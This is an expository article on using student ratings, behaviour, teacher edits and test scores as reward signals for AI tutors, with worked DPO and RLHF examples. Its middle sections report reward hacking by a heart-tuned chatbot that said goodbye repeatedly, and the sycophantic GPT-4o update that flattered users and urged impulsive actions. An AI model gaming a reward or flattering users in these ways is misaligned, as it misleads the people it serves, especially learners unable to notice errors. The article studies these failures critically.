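# Training AI tutors on student data: learner and teacher feedback as a reward signal

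## How a tutoring model is tuned and what counts as learning

An AI tutor is a program that helps a student work through a subject in conversation by discussing problems, commenting on answers and giving hints. In early systems such as AutoTutor, people wrote every hint and feedback rule by hand. Newer tutors run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. As Adak, Hazra and colleagues point out in their survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a developer can now create a fluent tutor with a single prompt. Some of these products already reach millions of students.

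A language model trained to answer correctly will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often withholds it and asks a question or points out the mistake. Developers therefore make a tutoring model by prompting or training a general model to behave like a teacher. Student records are an obvious source of training data because they show what students typed, how they rated the replies, what they answered next, and how their teachers corrected the model. To train on these records, a developer converts them into a reward signal, a number that the model is trained to increase.

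### One exchange and the traces it leaves

Suppose a student, Lena, is working on a word problem from *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer and Hartwig, 2023). Jo runs a quarter of a kilometre and Mo runs half as far as Jo, so how far does Mo run? Lena adds the two fractions and types 3/4. This problem requires multiplication, but her answer would be right for the almost identical problem that Rohrer and Hartwig set beside it, in which Mo runs half a kilometre *farther* than Jo.

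The tutor asks whether Mo ran more or less than Jo. Lena writes that it must be less, so the answer is half of a quarter, or 1/8. She clicks the thumbs-up under the tutor's reply. That evening her teacher reads some of the class's conversations, decides that a drawing would have worked better, and rewrites the hint. Three weeks later Lena takes a paper test without the tutor. The test includes one problem of each kind.

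Lena's corrected answer reaches the developer's logs within a minute of the hint. The software also automatically records how long she paused, whether she asked for more help, and whether she went on to another problem. The thumbs-up follows a moment later, and the teacher's rewritten hint a few hours after that. The test score takes three weeks to arrive, and by then Lena has had more lessons, done homework, and perhaps asked the tutor about fifty other problems.

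In *Learning to Prompt* (2026), Chang, Hogan and colleagues tested an adaptive tutor with 359 Dutch high-school students and found that they often skipped the exercises meant to follow the chat. With the platform's usual prompt, only 19.6% of conversations led to formal practice on the same day, so the rest produced no exercise score to train on.

### The training loop

Using such traces to change a model takes five steps: record, label, reward, update and redeploy. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech carried out all five in a university probability course with roughly 300 students a term. Their model drafted comments on homework, and teaching assistants approved, changed or replaced each one before a student saw it.

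The developer has to save the full input behind each of the model's replies, because training will later reuse it. For Lena, that means the problem, her answer of 3/4, the earlier conversation and the tutor's instructions. Woodrow and colleagues stored the instructions, the question, a teaching assistant's sample solution and the student's work.

A person or another model then attaches a **label**, or judgement, to the reply. Lena's thumbs-up is a label, and so is her teacher's edit. Chang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label each conversation for 14 features, such as whether the tutor built up support gradually and whether the student showed understanding.

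**Reward.** Labels have to become a number, or at least an ordering. Chang and colleagues added up their 14 yes-or-no features, weighting each by how well it correlated with learning outcomes that people had labelled. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues used a simpler formula in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025):

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) r$$

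Here $y$ is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, $r$ is a score between 0 and 1 for teaching quality, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, by default one half. GPT-4o supplied $r$ from a rubric. The probability $y$ came from a knowledge-tracing model, which estimates from past answers what a student knows in order to predict the next one. (Scarlatos and colleagues had no access to real students on the scale they needed, so a prediction stood in for the answer.)

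With invented numbers for Lena's case, the hint about more or less might get $y = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$, for a total of 0.75. A reply that tells her to multiply and gives the result might get $y = 0.8$ and $r = 0.4$, for a total of 0.60. Scarlatos and colleagues called one reply better only when the gap exceeded 0.1, so the hint counts as better here, with a gap of 0.15.

A test score makes this step harder because the score reflects three weeks of tutoring, and the developer has to decide how much of it to credit to a single hint, a problem called credit assignment. Adak and colleagues describe two ways to handle it. Developers can score each reply immediately, using a predicted outcome instead of the actual one, or they can keep one score for the whole conversation and estimate each reply's share by simulating how the conversation might have continued from that point.

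The update step changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Usually this means changing the language model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Chang and colleagues instead left the language model unchanged and trained a small "router" that picks one of 20 teaching prompts according to subject and topic.

In the redeployment step, students start using the new version, and its replies are recorded for the next round. Chang and colleagues collected new data for their router every day. Woodrow and colleagues completed one cycle per assignment. After the assistants graded, the model trained on an average of 1,408 examples for about seven hours on three graphics processors, and the new version then drafted comments on the next homework.

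Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutoring systems and found that only 15 involved training specific to tutoring. The rest relied on prompts or unmodified general-purpose models.

### Imitation, reward or evaluation

The word "training" is ambiguous about how a developer uses a student's record. The developer can use it as an example for the model to copy, as a source of reward, or only to check a finished model.

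*PERSA* (2026), a method for writing feedback in a particular professor's style, keeps the first two uses in separate datasets. One contains comments the professor wrote, for the model to imitate. The other contains pairs of comments, with the one the professor would prefer marked. To build a tutor, developers train the model to imitate the teacher's side of the conversation. If they train it on the student's side, they get a simulated student, which should produce responses like 3/4.

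A model trained by imitation can reproduce the errors in the text it copies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which we want a language model to be aware of but not to assert half the time. A reward scores replies that the model or someone else has produced, rather than supplying text to copy, and training shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones.

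When the record is used only for evaluation, it does not change the model's weights. Woodrow and colleagues compared their models on student submissions that neither the first nor the later model had seen in training, and the expert judges did not know which model had written which comment. If the developer keeps Lena's test score out of training, it can also serve as an independent check on a tutor tuned on something else, such as ratings. In the survey by Adak and colleagues, 77 of the 88 studies evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, and 34 measured any later outcome for a learner or a task.

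### Supervised fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning the data are good replies, and the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t})\right]$$

The input $x$ is the problem plus the student's work, and $y^\star$ is the reply that a teacher wrote, split into small pieces of text, with $y^\star_t$ as the $t$-th piece. The model $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the teacher's next piece after reading the input and the earlier pieces. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. A piece adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 0.11 if the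 model gave it 0.9. Woodrow and colleagues trained their first model this way because they started with past students' work and assistants' comments on it, but no comparisons between comments.

Comparisons are often easier to collect than well-written examples. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same input, with a mark on the better one. To turn pairs into a score, developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a judge prefers the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$:

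$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A thumbs-up like Lena's does not fit this form, because she saw only one reply. The developer can either train the reward model to predict the click directly or find another reply to the same input for comparison.

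Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The tutoring model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high scorers more likely. The goal that Rafailov and colleagues give for this stage has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each reply's reward. If the tuned model has become ten times more likely than the starting model to write a certain hint, and $\beta$ is 0.1, that hint loses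 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer to everything. This matters because hard optimization tends to find replies that earn a high reward without serving the reward's purpose.

The reward can be computed without a model of human preferences. In *StudentSim* (2026), a chess tutor comments on a wrong move that a real student once made, and a simulated student then proposes a new move. The reward depends on how much better the new move is according to the chess engine Stockfish. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues trained a tutor on live conversations with simulated students. Their reward uses an adjustable weight to balance the quality of the teaching against the student's success in solving the problem.

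### Direct preference optimization on one pair

Reinforcement learning from a reward model is laborious because developers have to train several models and keep generating fresh replies during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, tunes a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The trick is some algebra on the penalized goal above. For any reward $r$, the best possible model under that goal takes the starting model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn this around and the reward can be read off the model:

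$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be hopelessly expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible reply. But it depends only on the input, and Bradley–Terry uses only the *difference* between two rewards for the same input, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

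For Lena's exchange the symbols are:

- $x$: the tutor's instructions, the problem about Jo and Mo, and Lena's answer of 3/4.
- $y_w$, the preferred reply: the question whether Mo ran more or less than Jo.
- $y_l$, the other reply: an instruction to multiply 1/4 by 1/2, with the result, 1/8.
- $\mathcal{D}$: the dataset of all such triples, over which $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average.
- $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$: the model in training and the frozen starting model. Each gives a probability to a whole reply.
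- $\rho(y)$: the ratio of those two probabilities, which is above 1 if training has made the reply $y$ likelier.
- $\beta$: how strongly the loss counts a given shift away from the starting model.
- $\sigma$: the function defined above, which turns any number into a probability.

At first the two models are identical, $\rho$ equals 1 for both replies, and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the giveaway. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss drops to 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, it drops only to 0.63. To reach 0.41, the model would have to shift the odds between the two replies by a factor of 1,024 instead of 4. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move far from its starting point. Scarlatos and colleagues chose 0.1 because they found that the predicted rate of correct answers rose only when their tutor had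 that freedom.

Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order and very small for those it already ranks clearly right.

The formula does not depend on why $y_w$ won. Scarlatos and colleagues made their pairs from computed scores, as in the example with 0.75 and 0.60. Woodrow and colleagues made theirs from what teaching assistants did with two suggested comments. If the teaching assistant picked one, it won over the other. If the assistant edited a comment or wrote a new one, the assistant's version won over both suggestions, which gave two pairs. A student's click or a test result could also determine the winner.

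### Learning and performance

If the tutor's purpose is for Lena to learn, which reply should win depends on what counts as learning. Psychologists distinguish learning from performance, a distinction missing from the logs. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports long-term retention and transfer. Retention means that the student still has the knowledge after a period without using it. Transfer means that the student can apply it in situations unlike the one in which they acquired it. Performance is what an observer can measure during instruction or immediately afterwards, and it goes up and down for temporary reasons.

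Lena's answer of 1/8, which she typed a minute after a hint, is in-session performance. Her learning outcome is what she can do later without help. On the test three weeks later, a problem of the same kind with new numbers checks retention, and a problem about scaling down a recipe checks transfer.

The study method that gives better recall after a few minutes can give worse recall days later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read short passages about the sun and about sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down whatever they could remember of the other, with no feedback. Students recalled 81% of the reread passage and 75% of the other after five minutes, 54% and 68% after two days, and 42% and 56% after a week.

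The gap was wider in a second experiment. Students who read a passage four times recalled 83% of it after five minutes and 40% after a week. Those who read it once and then tried three times to recall it remembered 71% after five minutes and 61% after a week. At the end of the first session, the repeated readers also expected to remember the passage better in a week, rating their future recall 4.8 out of 7, against 4.0 for the other group. Anyone who chose a method by the five-minute scores would have picked the one that led to worse recall a week later.

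Like rereading, help from a teacher can improve performance at first but make it worse later. Soderstrom and Bjork review a 1968 study in which people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them. The guided group did better during training, but the unguided group did better six weeks later, when no one had guidance.

In mathematics, the best-known cases concern the order of practice problems and are directly relevant to Lena's mistake. In an ordinary block of exercises, every problem needs the same operation, so a student can get them all right without deciding whether to add or multiply. In *The Effect of Interleaving Practice* (2010), Taylor and Rohrer gave children four kinds of problem, either in blocks or mixed together. Mixing lowered the children's scores during practice but doubled them on a test a day later, apparently because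 the children had become better at matching each problem to its procedure.

The size of the benefit in ordinary schools is less certain. In a trial across 54 seventh-grade classes that Rohrer and Hartwig describe, students who had done mostly mixed practice scored 61% on an unannounced test a month later, against 38% for mostly blocked practice. The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES) puts that effect at 0.83 standard deviations. In *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Matlen reports preliminary results from a broader replication with 813 students in eight districts working on a digital platform. The results after four weeks also favored mixed practice, but by only 0.18 standard deviations, on the edge of statistical significance. Rohrer and Hartwig also think that weaker students may need more blocked practice before they meet mixed problems, so a hard practice session is not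 good in itself.

Lena's exchange, then, produced four kinds of signal, and they sit at different distances from the test on paper.

| Signal | Who supplies it | How soon | How often | What it measures directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's rating | The student, by a click or a score | Seconds after the reply | Only when the student chooses to rate | Whether the student approved of the reply at that moment |
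| Behaviour: next answers, revisions, time spent, further use | The student, through the software's logs | Seconds to the same day | Nearly every turn, though students may skip follow-up exercises | What the student did next, with the tutor still at hand |
| Teacher's judgement: choices, edits, scores | A teacher or teaching assistant | Hours to days | Whenever a teacher reviews the work | Which reply the teacher would rather give |
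| Later test | The student, on questions that a school or researcher sets and marks | Days to months | A few times a term | What the student can do unaided on those questions on that day |

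## Learners' ratings as a reward

Lena's thumbs-up takes a single click, which makes it the easiest signal to collect from her exchange. Meta and OpenAI, which both run general chatbots, have described what happened when they trained models on clicks like this. Education researchers have studied whether students learn more from the teaching they rate highly.

### From clicks to a score

A developer can record a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. Star ratings can stay on their five-point scale, or the developer can count four and five stars as 1 and anything lower as 0. A reaction such as a heart is harder to convert because it has no negative counterpart, so the developer has to decide what it means when a user doesn't react.

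In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) preferred hearts to thumbs as feedback on Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot whose users can hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart. They did so partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would come back. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

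About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, so silence counted the same as dislike. With one heart per thousand messages, a classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories) could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". They therefore built a training set of one million replies in which 10% had hearts. On this set they trained a fairly small language model to minimize

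$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s \log p(x,y) + (1-s)\log\big(1-p(x,y)\big)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the label, $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a heart. If the classifier predicts 0.02, the loss is 0.02 when no heart comes and 3.9 when one does. Training therefore strongly pushes the classifier to detect what hearted replies have in common.

Hearts are a hundred times as common in the training set as in real use, so $p$ overestimates the chance of a heart in real use. A prediction of 0.5 that is accurate for the training set corresponds to a chance of about 0.9% with the real chatbot. This does little harm in training, because the developer mainly needs to know which of several replies would score highest.

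The classifier predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted reply higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also ran ten versions of the chatbot, none of them tuned for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried it.

They also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on ratings of single replies instead of preference pairs. They took a public dataset of pairs, discarded one reply from each, and kept the other with its label. A reward model trained on this data was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies. A thumbs-up like Lena's is therefore usable even though she saw only one reply. But the labels in this test were cleaner than ordinary clicks, because the people who gave them had compared two replies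 side by side.

### Hearts as a training target

Han and colleagues then used the classifier as a reward. They trained three versions of a larger model, all with the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt, and the update moved the model toward the highest-scoring reply. Afterwards, randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

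| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and by 28% in the aggressive one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, fell by 16% in the aggressive version. Both tuned versions also broke safety rules slightly more often than the baseline.

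The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. The tuned models also tried to end conversations. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. One tuned model answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, since the goodbyes raised the score without improving the chatbot. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where it made sense.

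These results come from a general chatbot. Hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Students working on fractions would probably reward other things. Han and colleagues also found that their classifier was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and considered it useful only for improving tone and style. This weakness would matter more in a tutor, where the reward has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

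### The question that nobody rates

A second Meta project found a bias more directly relevant to teaching. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict several kinds of user behaviour, including whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with a reward model built from trained annotators' choices, so the users' behaviour carried information about quality.

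Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided not to use them as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They had noticed that users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question early in a conversation and then rate the final, concrete answer, so the thumbs-up classifier favoured wordy replies over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. The classifiers also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

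A failed release made Nie and colleagues more cautious. A reward model built on user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. Another reward model, built on internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried the new version, the main measure of how much they used the characters was 2.9% lower. The team kept the thumbs-up predictions for a smaller job, helping to rank candidate replies when choosing examples for the model to imitate.

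Neither Meta project involved a tutor, so the effect on tutors has to be inferred. A tutor that teaches by asking questions mostly produces the kind of reply that users leave unrated. Lena did click on the question about more or less, but if students follow the pattern that Nie and colleagues saw, many would click only on the later reply that confirms 1/8. If the developer scores unrated replies as 0, a conversation with three good questions and one confirmation would then count as three failures and one success, even though the student learned from the questions.

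Suppose students give a thumbs-up to 1 in 200 guiding questions and to 1 in 20 replies that state the answer (both numbers are invented). An accurate classifier would then score a question at 0.005 and an answer at 0.05. If the tutor drafts three questions and one worked solution, and training favours the highest-scoring draft, it will favour the worked solution every time. The preferred and rejected replies in the pair from Lena's exchange would swap places. The tutor would gradually replace guiding questions with answers, even though no student had complained about the questions.

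The heart-tuned chatbots moved in this direction, asking roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline in Han and colleagues' count. This is weak support, because the count was of closing offers such as "How can I help you further?", which a tutor can drop with little loss.

A developer can reduce the problem by applying the rating to the whole conversation, which rewards the questions too but brings back the difficulty of deciding how much credit each one deserves. The developer can also compare questions only with other questions, or leave unrated replies out of the data. The bias may also be weaker if the teacher has told the class that the tutor is supposed to ask questions.

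### The GPT-4o rollback

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, had a related fault. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them even when this made its answers less accurate or helpful. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. In its first, short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

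A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the update as a combination of several changes, including an additional reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, so the new reward had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company did not report how much each change contributed, so the episode cannot show how much harm the clicks did on their own.

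OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. The company had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, so it was using the same kind of feedback to train the model and to test it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

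A sycophantic tutor might have told Lena that adding the fractions was a sensible approach. She would have had no reason to object, since she believed 3/4 was right. Adults asking a chatbot for advice can sometimes tell that it is flattering them, but a student with a misconception lacks the knowledge needed to notice the tutor's mistake.

### Ratings in a programming course

Evidence from an actual tutor comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied an introductory programming course in which a tutor built on GPT-4 commented on every program that failed a test. The student could then rate the comment on a five-point scale with unusually specific labels:

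- 5: helpful, and everything is fixed
- 4: helpful, but not everything is fixed
- 3: not helpful, but it made sense
- 2: not helpful, and it did not make sense
- 1: misleading or wrong

Students rated about 38% of the 10,235 submissions in the sample, a far higher share than the one in a thousand at Meta AI.

Niousha and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or 5 as "helpful" and asked what predicted them. They used another model, GPT-4.1, to score each comment on several aspects of teaching quality. They also used it to estimate what share of the comment's sentences had influenced the student's next edit, and what share of those the student had applied correctly. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a helpful rating when the others stay the same.

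With all the factors included, the odds of a favorable rating were about 1.5 times as high when every sentence of the feedback influenced the edit as when none did, and 1.2 times as high when the student applied all the advice correctly as when they applied none correctly. Relevant guidance multiplied the odds by 1.4, while clearly identifying a mistake multiplied them by 0.6, so students apparently wanted to hear what to do next more than what they had done wrong. Whether the tutor withheld the answer made no significant difference to the rating, though it made a large difference to the edits that followed.

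These effects are detectable in almost 4,000 ratings, but together they explain very little. Niousha and colleagues report a pseudo-R², which measures how much better a model fits than one that predicts the same chance for every comment. On this measure, where zero means no improvement, the value was 0.0048 for teaching quality alone, 0.0047 for the students' edits alone and 0.0064 for both. The researchers had expected low values because a rating also depends on things they did not measure, such as the student's prior knowledge and the difficulty of the task.

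They conclude that the rating is more strongly associated with what students do with a comment than with the comment's teaching quality. The coefficients for the edits are steadier, but the two sets of factors fit the ratings about equally badly. Part of the link between ratings and successful edits may also come from the scale, since a 5 means that everything is fixed.

The fit may be low because students notice something valuable that GPT-4.1's judgements miss, or because their ratings are mostly noise. The Berkeley data don't show which explanation is right. In either case, training a tutor to earn a rating of 5 would do little to improve the qualities that the researchers set out to measure.

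### Who rates and who stays silent

In the Berkeley sample, 274 of 681 students rated at least one comment in autumn 2024, and 639 of 958 did so in autumn 2025, when the course used a revised tutor. The revised tutor got better ratings, but a much larger share of the second class took part, so the difference could come from the change in who answered as well as the change of tutor. The ratings also cover only failed programs, so students who passed every test at the first attempt had nothing to rate.

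Average ratings can mislead when some students are less likely to leave one. In a hypothetical class of 100, half the students are confident and half are struggling. The tutor's questions appeal to 80% of the confident students and 30% of the struggling ones, so 55% of the class approves. If 40% of the confident students and 10% of the struggling ones leave a rating, the developer receives 25 ratings, 20 of them from confident students, and sees an approval rate of 70%. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make the developer more confident in that figure without correcting it.

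The developer can correct for missing ratings if it knows which students don't submit them, for example by giving more weight to ratings from groups that seldom rate. This works only if the struggling students who submit ratings resemble those who don't.

The handling of missing ratings also matters. Han and colleagues counted a missing rating as 0, which penalizes replies to people who never rate anything. At Berkeley, missing ratings were left out, so the reward mainly reflects the opinions of frequent raters.

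Differences between topics can also distort the reward, as differences between kinds of conversation did at Meta. If students enjoy geometry more than fractions, a reward model can learn to give geometry high scores whatever the tutor writes. Comparing replies to the same input removes this problem because the topic is the same for both. Ordinary chatbots rarely get the same input twice, but in a school, hundreds of students work on the same problem and many make the same mistake. A developer can then pair a well-rated reply to that mistake with a badly rated one.

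Some ratings are also insincere. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", and a few users who rate dishonestly can alter a model trained on their ratings.

### The feeling of learning

Even honest ratings from every student might not reflect learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues tested this in physics classes at Harvard in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019). They randomly divided students into two groups for two classes. In one class, each group listened to a fluent lecture in which the instructor solved the example problems. In the other, the students first tried to solve the problems in small groups, and then the instructor showed them the solution. Both formats used the same handouts, slides and solutions.

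At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test written by an author who had not seen the teaching materials. The 149 students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes than after the lectures, but they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. The average student from the active class therefore scored higher than about two-thirds of the lecture group.

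Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to fluency, the ease with which students take in an explanation. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively, which they took to mean clearly and smoothly, felt they had learned more. Once the analysis accounted for this impression, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. The students seem to have taken their effort as a sign that the teaching wasn't working.

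Students with more background in physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately. That is discouraging for training a tutor on ratings, because its users are usually beginners in the subject they ask about. In another course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk early in the term about why effortful classes feel worse than they are. By the end of the term, over 65% of the students reported a better opinion of active learning. Students' ratings of a tutor may likewise depend on what a teacher has told them about it, regardless of the quality of its replies.

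A guiding question resembles the active class, and a clean worked solution resembles the lecture. If the Harvard pattern holds for tutors, ratings would favour the worked solution even among students who rate every reply. The comparison is limited because the students rated whole classes taught by human instructors. They also took the test within minutes of the class, so it measured performance and not retention.

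Universities have collected ratings for much longer, through questionnaires that students fill in at the end of a course. The best studies use large courses in which different instructors teach parallel sections and everyone takes the same final exam. If students learn more from instructors they rate highly, sections with high ratings should also have high exam scores. A 1981 review found a correlation of 0.43, which defenders of the questionnaires have cited ever since.

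Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, traced that result to small studies. Two of them had compared only five sections each and reported correlations of about 0.9 and −0.8. In a small study, only a very large correlation is statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published studies overstate the link. The large studies found little or no correlation. Uttl and colleagues found no significant correlation between ratings and learning when they combined all the studies they could find.

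A questionnaire about a whole course differs from a click on one reply because it can reflect the student's grades, the instructor's accent, or annoyance that the course was compulsory. Still, the result gives developers reason to doubt that the errors in ratings will cancel out if they collect enough of them. Averaging removes random noise, but it leaves any preference that most students share.

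Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, compared AI feedback with educators' feedback on both student ratings and learning. They recruited 197 college students online for a one-hour lesson on how pictures and words work together in teaching materials. One group received fixed comments that educators had written for the course. The other received comments that GPT-5 adapted to each answer, along with the most relevant lecture slide and an optional audio explanation.

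The students with AI feedback were more satisfied, at 4.46 out of 5 against 4.19. They also found the comments clearer and more specific, and reported less mental effort. Both groups scored higher on a test after the lesson than on the same test before it. After adjustment for the first score, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.34). "Equivalent" in the title is a little strong, because a study of this size could miss a modest difference in either direction, and no later test checked retention. A developer who chose by ratings would have picked the AI feedback, with no gain or loss in learning that this test could detect.

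Ratings ran opposite to test scores in the physics classes and showed no clear relation to learning in the course questionnaires or the online lesson. None of these studies compared students' ratings of a tutor's individual replies with what the same students could do weeks later. A developer would need that comparison before treating a thumbs-up as a measure of learning.

### What ratings are good for

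Ratings can be useful in a more limited role. In *AXIS* (2016), Williams, Kim and colleagues built a system that asks learners to write, revise and evaluate explanations while they solve a problem. A machine-learning algorithm uses the evaluations to choose which explanation the next learner sees, and adjusts its choices as more learners respond. An instructor can have the system compare explanations by learners' ratings or by their performance on a related problem. Writing an explanation also helps the learner who writes it.

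This arrangement avoids several of the chatbots' problems. All the candidates explain the same answer, so learners never rate a question against a solution. The ratings select among explanations that people have already written, rather than training a model to write new ones. If learners prefer a charming but shallow explanation, more students will see it, but the instructor can find and remove it. A model in training isn't limited to a fixed list, so it can drift toward replies that nobody wrote or rated, as Meta's chatbot did with its repeated goodbyes. Ratings in AXIS can still reward fluency over substance, so performance on a related problem would be a better criterion wherever the instructor can collect it.

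Students are also best placed to notice some faults, such as a confusing hint, which a teacher who has understood fractions for thirty years may miss. The Berkeley scale makes such reports easy to act on. A comment that students mark as making no sense needs rewording, one that made sense but did not help may need a different hint, and one marked as wrong needs a fact-check. Even in its account of the rollback, OpenAI said thumbs data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

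A missing thumbs-down is much weaker evidence about a reply's quality than a thumbs-down. Students cannot report a tutor's error if they also believe it is correct, and many do not report anything. Low ratings therefore identify only some of the bad replies.

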